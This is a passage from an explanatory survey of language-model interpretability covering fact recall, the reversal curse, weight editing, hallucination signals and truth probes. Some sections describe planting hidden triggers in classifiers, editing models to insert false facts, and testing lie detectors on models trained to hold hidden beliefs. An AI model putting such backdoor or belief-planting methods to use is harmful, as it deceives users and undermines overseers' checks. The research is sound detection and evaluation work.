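Ablating neurons works on a finished model and takes effect immediately. It doesn't require access to the training data, so outside researchers can use it on open models such as Llama. But the ablation has to stay in place whenever the model runs, and it affects every task that uses those neurons. Correcting the data requires another round of training and access that usually only the developer has, but it removes the cause of the association, so no neurons have to be ablated afterwards.

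Neither repair would suit the other problem. The error about 9.11 may not come from faulty data, because verse 9:11 does follow 9:8 and a model should know that. A developer would have to add data instead, such as comparisons of decimals in many formats. For the language problem, ablating the neurons that represent Russian would harm people who write in Russian and expect a Russian answer.

Ablating a concept only during fine-tuning, as Casademunt and colleagues did with other unwanted cues, would not solve the language problem either. If traces of translation were ablated while the model trained on the faulty pairs, it would still learn that English prompts occasionally have Russian replies. In the invented example, it might then answer one in 1,000 English messages in Russian, whoever wrote them. If the faulty pairs are the cause, removing or retranslating them is the only one of these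 repairs that addresses it. Transluce measured the effect of its ablation, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report how often Opus 4.6 switched languages before or after they found the data.

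## Facts a model stores but cannot combine: two-step questions and reversed questions

Llama's mistake about 9.11 and Claude's Russian replies seem to come from irrelevant associations. A model can also fail when it has the right ones. It may store the facts that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono, yet give the wrong name for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Or it may correctly name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son when given her name. How a transformer recalls a single fact helps explain both failures.

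### How a transformer recalls one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced facts through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer version of GPT-2. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching from a clean run into a corrupted one. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct completion is "Seattle", they corrupt the run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model then usually fails to predict "Seattle". They keep the noise but restore one activation $h$ from the clean run.

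The effect of $h$ is the amount of probability it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector of the residual stream, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs had a much larger effect (up to 6.6 points) than attention outputs (1.6 points). When the researchers froze the MLPs there at their corrupted values, restoring the vector in the lowest layers no longer helped. It seems that the early vector identifies the subject and the MLPs in the middle layers add the facts the model stores about it.

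Causal tracing shows where this information is, but not how it gets to the end of the prompt. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied how it gets there by blocking attention between chosen tokens in prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is Apple.

Recall begins at the last token of the subject, where early MLP layers add many facts at once. When Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to read the model's internal vector at that token, the top words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off ten early MLP layers in a row cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers in the same way cut it by less than 30%.

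The relation ("is owned by") then reaches the final token. Blocking attention from the final token to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%. This second effect peaked in later layers, so the relation seems to reach the final token before information from the subject does.

Finally, attention heads extract the answer from the subject's enriched vector. For 68.2% of the questions, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 XL wrote an update that pointed to the answer more strongly than to any other token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads do more than copy the most prominent fact. In 30.2% of these extractions, a head's weights linked the subject to the answer, which means that models store some facts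 in attention heads as well as in MLPs.

Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J only on questions these models answered correctly. Other model families may work differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but reports that Qwen models rely more on attention.

### When the second step starts too late

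The prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" doesn't name John Lennon, so the model has to work out who the performer is at the word "Imagine". By the time it has identified Lennon, it has already used some of the early layers that normally add facts about a person. Each layer runs only once per token, so the model can find Lennon's spouse only if later layers also hold that fact.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on six open models with 82,020 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To exclude guesses, they dropped a question if the model still answered correctly with "Imagine" or "the performer of" removed. For each model, they then took between 202 and 595 questions where it could answer each step on its own but not the two together.

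To see what an activation represents, the researchers copied it into a second prompt that lists names with short descriptions, and let the model continue the list. Activations from "Imagine" produced the performer's name in 41 to 78% of cases, including many in which the model's final answer was wrong. When the model answered correctly, the spouse's name appeared at the last token about 4 to 9 layers later on average. This order fits a two-step process, but the percentages are less certain. The researchers tried many layers and three samples each, and an activation copied into an early layer of the second prompt is processed further by the layers after it.

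Biran and colleagues suspected that failures occur when the first answer arrives too late. They tested this with back-patching, which takes the vector at a later layer $s$ and inserts it at an earlier layer $t$ in a second run of the same prompt:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_s, \qquad t < s.$$

The early layers then process the token again, with the performer's name already in the vector. The table shows where the first answer appeared on average and how many failures back-patching repaired at each of two tokens.

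| Model | Layers | First answer, successes | First answer, failures | Repaired at "Imagine" | Repaired at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

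The timing only weakly supports the explanation. In Llama 3 8B, the first answer came clearly later when the model failed, but the difference was small in most of the other models and reversed in two of them.

In failures, information also seemed to leave "Imagine" too early. In Llama 3 8B, it first moved to the last token around layer 7, before the performer's name appeared around layer 12. But part of this measurement used a looser criterion for failures. It counted any change in the output as a sign that information had moved, whereas for successes the model had to lose the right answer. This difference alone could make the movement seem earlier in failures.

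Back-patching is better evidence because it changes the outcome, but the repair rates are upper limits. A failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the answer by luck, about 39% of failures would count as repaired. The real pairs are not independent, and the successes were not random. In Llama 2 13B, the patches that worked at the last token mostly moved vectors from late layers to early ones, as the explanation predicts. Trying the same patches on one-step questions that the model gets wrong would show how much of the gain comes from the number of attempts.

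For every question the model already answered correctly, at least one back-patch left the answer intact. To use the method in practice, someone would have to choose the layers before knowing the answer. Biran and colleagues leave that problem to future work and expect written reasoning to be far more effective than back-patching.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Anthropic described a successful case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active, although the prompt did not name the state. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

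Dallas and Austin often occur in the same texts, so a model could link them directly, without representing Texas. The swap is important because such a link can't explain why the answer changed to Sacramento. Anthropic's researchers also found signs of a direct link working alongside the two-step route. A correct answer to a two-step question is therefore weak evidence that a model has combined two facts.

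Yang, Kassner and colleagues try to exclude such links in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by leaving out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. For instance, having read "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" in the same text would help a model name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year she was born.

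A stricter solution is to invent the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts. The models could not combine two made-up facts without writing out the first answer, but they could sometimes combine a made-up fact with a real one. Perhaps a fact from fine-tuning is stored only in the layers that a one-step question uses, while a fact that appeared many times in the training data is available in more layers. That would fit the account of Biran and colleagues, but the experiment doesn't show where the models stored either kind of fact.

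### Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, such as Tom Cruise, whose mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. It succeeded 79% of the time, yielding 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked for the child of each parent, and GPT-4 named the right child for only 33%, even with ten attempts per question. The second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right, so the gap is larger than the difference between 79% and 33% suggests.

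These questions do not isolate the effect of direction. The parents are less famous than their children, so GPT-4 may not recognise their names, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid answering questions about private people. Llama-1 models without such training showed the same gap, but it is still unclear how often each order occurred in their training data.

Berglund and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented people, such as Uriah Hawthorne, composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences put the description first, the largest model produced the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When they put the name first, it produced the description from the name 50.0% of the time and the name from the description 0.0% of the time. In that reversed test, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than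 a random name from the training set, so it had not even partly learned the reverse. Adding paraphrases, more data or examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

The recall pathway suggests why models fail on reversed questions. When a model trains on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", it has to predict the mother after reading the son's name. Training therefore changes the weights so that the vector at "Cruise" contains information about his mother. The reverse question requires the vector at "Pfeiffer" to contain information about her son, but the model never has to predict him from her name in that sentence. Berglund and colleagues offer this only as a sketch of an explanation. Model editing provides some support for it. After Meng and colleagues edit the fact that the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle, they need a second edit to change the model's answer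 about Seattle's iconic landmark.

Storage under the subject explains where the missing information would have to be, but the training method seems to be the deeper cause of failures on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. The two models differ in other ways, but a new fine-tuning method also raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points, so transformers don't have to store facts in only one direction.

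*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes training on every text twice, once in the normal order and once reversed, with names left intact. The sentence about Tom Cruise would become roughly "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is mother's Tom Cruise". With the same total computation as ordinary training, this greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. The reverse-trained model also did better on standard tasks when both models used the same texts, which meant it was trained on twice as many tokens. Collecting more text is less promising, because rare facts may appear in only one order even in a very large dataset.

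Researchers discovered the reversal curse by testing outputs, not by inspecting activations. Knowing the pathway helps explain the failure and suggests testing facts that usually appear in text in one order.

### Editing a fact where it seems to sit

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, a developer might correct that fact by changing the weights there. Meng and colleagues built such a method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key $k_*$ is the MLP's inner activation at the last token of the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix to

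$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text. Multiplying by $k_*$ gives $\hat W k_* = Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, so the subject now retrieves the new value. The factor $C^{-1}$ limits the effect on other keys.

Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to insert false facts, and tested 7,500 of them. After an edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 40.4%. On average, edits generalised best in the middle layers, where tracing had also shown the largest effects.

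Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this agreement holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each at several layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers where tracing locates the fact. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

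One reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. However, they got similar results when they measured success on paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts instead of replacing them. Across all these tests, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

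Hase and colleagues found that edits also work far outside the middle layers, so a successful edit at a layer does not show that the model originally stored the fact there. Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. This partly agrees with Meng and colleagues, who had suggested that any middle layer could hold any fact.

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows which activations carry a fact, not which weights are best to change. They don't dismiss the method, which identified the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Geva and colleagues took the mismatch between tracing and editing as a reason to study the whole recall process. They found that attention heads also store facts, which makes a single storage site less plausible.

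Later editing methods still use the original idea. One of them, MEMIT, can change up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023). *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) notes that MEMIT and two newer methods, AlphaEdit and PMET, also rely on early and middle MLP layers playing a decisive role. These methods may still edit well, since an edit can work even if tracing did not find the right place. But developers should also test edited facts with reversed and two-step questions, because the model may still give the old answer if the second step of a question uses another copy of the fact in later layers.

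### Larger models and written reasoning

Scale has helped with two-step questions. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether recent models could combine facts they already knew when they had to answer immediately. One question asked which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (he died at 86, so the answer is radon). Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly, which was better than the newer Opus 4.5.

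Written reasoning removes the difficulty that Biran and colleagues describe. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the text and passes through every layer, so the early MLPs can add facts about him. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, the models that failed to combine two made-up facts silently were highly accurate when they wrote out the steps.

Making a model larger does not seem to fix the failure on reversed questions. Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and accuracy stayed near zero at every size. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the results do not show how the newest models would do.

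Written reasoning also helps less directly here, because the missing name is the answer itself, not an intermediate step. A model could list famous actors and recall each one's mother until it reaches Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but this works only if it lists the right person. Giving the model a document that states the fact is more reliable. Berglund and colleagues found that models can reverse a statement that is in the prompt, but not one they have seen only in training.

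## Recognising a name without knowing the facts

A model that can't recall the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could say so instead of naming someone else. Training on ordinary text does little to teach this, because a sentence that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" nearly always continues with a sport. Developers therefore fine-tune chat models to decline questions they can't answer, which works only if something in the activations distinguishes those questions from the rest. Studies of Gemma and Claude suggest that this distinction depends partly on whether the model recognises the name in the question. If so, a familiar name can lead a model to answer when it doesn't have the fact, producing a hallucination (a false statement presented as fact).

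### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the 2B and 9B versions for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped the names in between, although recognising a name and knowing the facts are most likely to differ for those names.

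They then applied SAEs to the activations at the last token of each name, where recall of facts about it begins. For feature $j$ and type of name $t$, they computed

$$s_{j,t} = f^{\text{known}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t},$$

where the two terms on the right are the shares of known and unknown names on which the feature is active. Swapping the two terms gives the score for unknown names. To find features that work for every type, they picked the one with the highest minimum,

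$$\max_j \min_t s_{j,t}.$$

A feature that separates players almost perfectly but fails on songs therefore scores badly. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens.

The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. One feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and one for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The team also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the features for unknown names were active more often than the features for known names.

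Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect refusals on 100 questions about unknown names. They added a feature's direction to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. Adding the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, and in one example the model also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, instead of refusing.

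The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector. Adding such a large vector shows what effect the direction can have, but not how much it normally contributes. In a more informative second experiment, the team altered every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write in the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

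The SAEs were trained on the base model, before Google fine-tuned it for chat, yet their features also affected refusals in the chat version. Fine-tuning may therefore have connected refusals to a signal that already existed. The signal also affects recall. When the researchers added the unknown-name feature, the later heads that extract facts paid less attention to the name.

### A default refusal in Claude

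Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same model in which they traced the steps from Dallas to Austin. They built a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the MLP neurons. For a given prompt, they graphed which features promote or suppress others, then tested the graph by changing those features in the original model.

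When asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it had no definite record of him. Without the chat format, it completed a sentence about his sport with "Pickleball". The graph for the apology contains "can't answer" features, which receive input from features that are active in any user-assistant conversation. Declining therefore seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency.

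When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku outputs "Basketball". To check this, the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, and Haiku output a seemingly random sport. When they inhibited the same features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes output words such as "Underspecified".

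Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. In Gemma, by contrast, the unknown-name feature had the larger effect. The two models may work differently, or the strength of the interventions may explain the difference. Lindsey and colleagues also needed changes much larger than the features' normal activations, and conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

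Haiku's answers about two researchers show how the mechanism could fail. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not co-write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, Haiku said that it could not name a paper with confidence.

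Several of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. But inhibiting them also made Haiku less certain about Jordan, where its answer was right, so the test does not show what distinguishes a false answer from a true one. A better test would compare the Karpathy prompt with one asking for something Haiku does know about him. If the same features were equally active for both, they would be responding to the name and not to the requested fact.

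Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes. That figure covers all their prompts, so it does not measure the share of hallucinations they can explain. The Karpathy case shows one way a false answer can arise, but not how often false answers arise that way.

### Familiar names and obscure facts

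The mechanism predicts that questions combining a familiar name with an obscure fact are especially risky. Let $a$ be the probability that the model answers and $c$ the probability that an answer is right. The share of questions that get a false answer is

$$F = a(1 - c).$$

Both $a$ and $c$ rise with familiarity, but if $a$ rises first, the risk is greatest at intermediate familiarity. The numbers in this table are invented.

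| Name | Model answers | Answers that are wrong | False answers | False answers if the model never declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 10% | 95% | 9.5% | 95% |
| Familiar | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Very famous | 98% | 10% | 9.8% | 10% |

The last column helps reconcile this prediction with other evidence. *PhantomBench* (2026) says it is well established that models invent most about concepts that are rare in their training data. This is expected if a model seldom declines to answer. Invention peaks at familiar names only if the model has learned to decline questions about unfamiliar ones.

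The closest test is *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), a small preprint on four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model. Brzezinka asked the models who or what each of 504 names referred to. The names were for athletes, writers, musicians and cities, and a third were famous, a third obscure and a third invented. A probe separated famous names from invented ones with an AUC of at least 0.99, even in the smallest model. It separated famous names from obscure real ones about as well.

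The model did not always describe a famous athlete correctly, even when it recognised the name. Brzezinka sampled five answers for each athlete and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the answers about the famous ones. The strict standard required all five answers to be correct. The lenient standard did too, but ignored harmless omissions and cut-off sentences.

| Model size (parameters) | Famous athletes described correctly, strict | Lenient |
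|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The lenient column is the fairer measure, because the strict grader could also penalise answers that the length limit had cut short. Small models often identified the athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

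This evidence supports half of the prediction, that a model can recognise a name and still get the facts wrong. It doesn't show whether recognition stops a model from refusing, because the Bielik models almost never refused. They declined twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers, even though two thirds were about obscure or invented athletes. A full test would take a model that sometimes declines to answer and ask it for equally obscure facts about famous and little-known people.

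Other studies help to explain why models recognise names without knowing the facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) finds that models know names better than dates, and that this gap widens as the subject becomes more prominent. Thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports a similar difference for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Among public figures the model recognised, it gave the right age for 97.1% but the right country of residence for only 87.2%.

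Recognition can also be wrong. In the same study, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna treated 14 to 20% of invented names as belonging to specific, known people, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet also matched 66% of slightly altered names to the real person. That may be harmless when the user mistypes a name, but it is risky when two people have similar names.

Familiarity does not determine which false answer a model gives. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) finds that 40 to 70% of wrong answers name something more popular than the right answer. This is weak evidence that popularity matters, since one might expect about half even if it played no part. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) finds that models made fewer errors on questions about scientists when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For one Claude setting, the error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2%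 otherwise. The paper instead attributes the errors to associations between particular people and fields, institutions or awards. That fits the Karpathy answer, in which Haiku linked a deep learning researcher to a famous deep learning paper.

### Can a probe read whether a statement is true?

A signal about the name can't prevent errors when the model lacks the fact, so a better safeguard would depend on the answer itself. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that was active at a token just before the answer and separated upcoming errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.73. This is better than guessing, but much weaker than the signals for familiar names. The feature also responded to news reports about undisclosed or unknown causes.

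Other researchers train probes to tell true statements from false ones. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a probe first proposed by Azaria and Mitchell, a small neural network that takes the activation near the end of a statement and estimates the probability that the statement is true. They trained it on activations from LLaMA 30B, using thousands of short sentences about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested it on a topic left out of the training data.

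They then tested the probe on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In a second attempt, they added the original sentences on the test topic to the training data, along with negated sentences on another topic. The table shows the probe's accuracy with activations from the last layer. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

| Topic | Ordinary sentences | Negated sentences | Negated, after extra training |
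|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

A probe that ignored the word "doesn't" would be right on about 17% of the negated scientific facts, because nearly all the answers it got right on the original sentences would become wrong. The actual accuracy, 40.8%, lies between that and chance. The probe may partly detect whether the words in a sentence usually go together, rather than whether the sentence is true. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude more generally that such probes learn something that correlates with truth only in the training sentences.

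A probe can fail on reworded text because it learned the wrong cue or because the model's own representation changed. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, separated these explanations by training a new probe on each altered version of the data. If even the new probe does badly, the distinction between true and false has become harder to read from the activations.

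They tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families on four sets of true and false statements. They added typing errors or stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated the statements, or translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right),$$

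where $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to token $u_i$ after the preceding ones. Text that the model finds hard to predict has a high perplexity.

Probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96 on the simplest set of statements. This fell as typing errors, punctuation and unusual word order raised the perplexity. Translation barely changed the perplexity but lowered the AUC even more. The decline was about equally steep for exam questions that the model normally answered correctly, so a good exam score does not guarantee a robust representation.

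The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. For the non-linear probe on this model and the MMLU exam questions, the paper gives a slope of −1.76 in one place and −0.53 in another. The slope also varied widely between models, from −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, so larger models were not necessarily more robust. The probes read only the last token, so they may have missed information elsewhere. Some alterations, such as punctuation noise, are unlike what users normally write.

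Negation did not lower the AUC of the non-linear probes. Haller and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem Levinstein and Herrmann found lies in the trained probe and not in the representation. But if every statement in a set is negated, a new probe trained on that set can detect whether the original statement was true and reverse the answer. It would score well even if the word "not" had no effect on the model's representations. Training and testing on a mixture of ordinary and negated statements would rule this out. Levinstein and Herrmann's second attempt came close to that test, and accuracy on negated statements was between 53 and 63% at all three layers they tried.

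### Detecting and reducing inventions

Signals of familiarity seem to carry over to new topics better than signals of truth do. When Brzezinka trained a probe on one type of name and tested it on another, the average AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99. It dropped substantially only in tests involving cities, which the prompts introduced with "What is" instead of "Who is". When the prompts used the same wording for both types, probes trained on writers recognised famous cities almost perfectly, so the difference in wording had caused the drop. But no internal measure consistently distinguished right from wrong answers about famous athletes across the models. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed, which requires no access to activations, gave an AUC of up to 0.87.

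Lie detectors have a related problem with unfamiliar data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 answers from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs than on models prompted to lie. These results apply only indirectly to hallucinations, because a model that invents a fact, unlike one that lies, may not have the right information.

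Some researchers have looked for individual neurons behind hallucinations. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that amplifying such neurons made models more likely to accept false premises and misleading context. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirms that these neurons predict hallucinations and that suppressing them changes accuracy more than suppressing random neurons does. However, no neuron was selected for all three question sets tested, so a developer can't expect one list of neurons to work everywhere.

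*Detection Without Correction* (2026) finds that probes can detect hallucinations, but that steering the activations along the probes' directions does not correct them. This is unsurprising if the model never stored the correct answer, since pushing the activations towards "true" can't supply it.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) instead uses probe scores during training to reward a model for retracting or correcting its own false claims. Combined with generating 32 candidates and keeping the best, this reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of those 58 percentage points, only 10 came from the model making fewer false claims initially, while 35 came from inserting the corrections into the text they correct and 13 from the corrections fixing claims. Most of the benefit therefore requires extra computation whenever someone uses the model. Training on a probe's score can also reward text that scores well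 without being accurate, so remaining errors should be counted without using the same probe.

Training a model to decline to answer is another possible repair, but it may work worst for familiar names. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers whose activations form a distinct cluster from those whose activations vary with the subject of the question. We would expect the second pattern when a model draws on stored facts about a subject it recognises. After training on 1,000 examples of the first kind, a Llama model declined 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of the second kind. Training directly on examples of the second kind raised the 28% only to 33%.

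## Tests with planted flaws: does looking inside find more?

Researchers have no complete list of a model's natural flaws, so they can't measure how many a tool misses. Some therefore plant a flaw by training a model to misbehave in a known way. They give the model to people or programs that don't know what the flaw is, and count how often these testers find it. They can then compare tools that read activations with tools that see only outputs. If they include some models with no planted flaw, they can also count false alarms.

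### Image classifiers with planted cues

Early tests used convolutional image networks, not transformers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained a small network and a ResNet-50 on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. To plant a flaw, they added a cue to the training images of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They measured how strongly a model $f$ relied on it by adding it to images that the model had put in other classes:

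$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big),$$

where $j$ is the class that had the cue in training. They called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85 and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

The tests covered three kinds of explanation. Attribution maps highlight the pixels that most influence an answer. TCAV measures how much an answer depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on an answer.

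On hand X-rays with a hospital tag, the similarity between the faulty model's attribution maps and an ideal map that highlights only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. The maps for the sound model, which ignored the tag, still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on it. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

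Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
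| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the faulty model. However, unwarned participants who used SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while those without explanations rated both the same. Only warned participants who used TCAV rejected the faulty model, and TCAV works only if someone already has a concept to test. These explanations seem better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this, arguing that some explanations can reveal cues that nobody suspected.

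In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted triggers, features that make a model give a particular wrong answer. For example, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to label photographs containing a fork as "cicada". Four of the 12 triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, four were visual styles such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects. The pasted pictures and styles worked on 82 to 100% of new images, but the objects on only 31 to 43%.

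The first test ran 16 attribution methods on images that contained a trigger. Most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector did, both on the ResNet-50 and on VGG-19, another convolutional network.

They then tested nine feature-synthesis methods, most of which generate pictures that push the model towards a chosen answer. These methods don't require images containing the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people averaged below 50% with every method. No method worked reliably for the style triggers.

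Several of the best methods came from research on adversarial attacks. Pictures made to activate neurons inside the network helped people less than pictures made to activate the output neuron for the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually activates a pattern across many neurons, so pictures for single neurons include a lot that is unrelated to the trigger. Testing in practice would be harder, because nobody would know which wrong answer to look for or have a list of eight possible triggers.

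### A language model with a hidden objective

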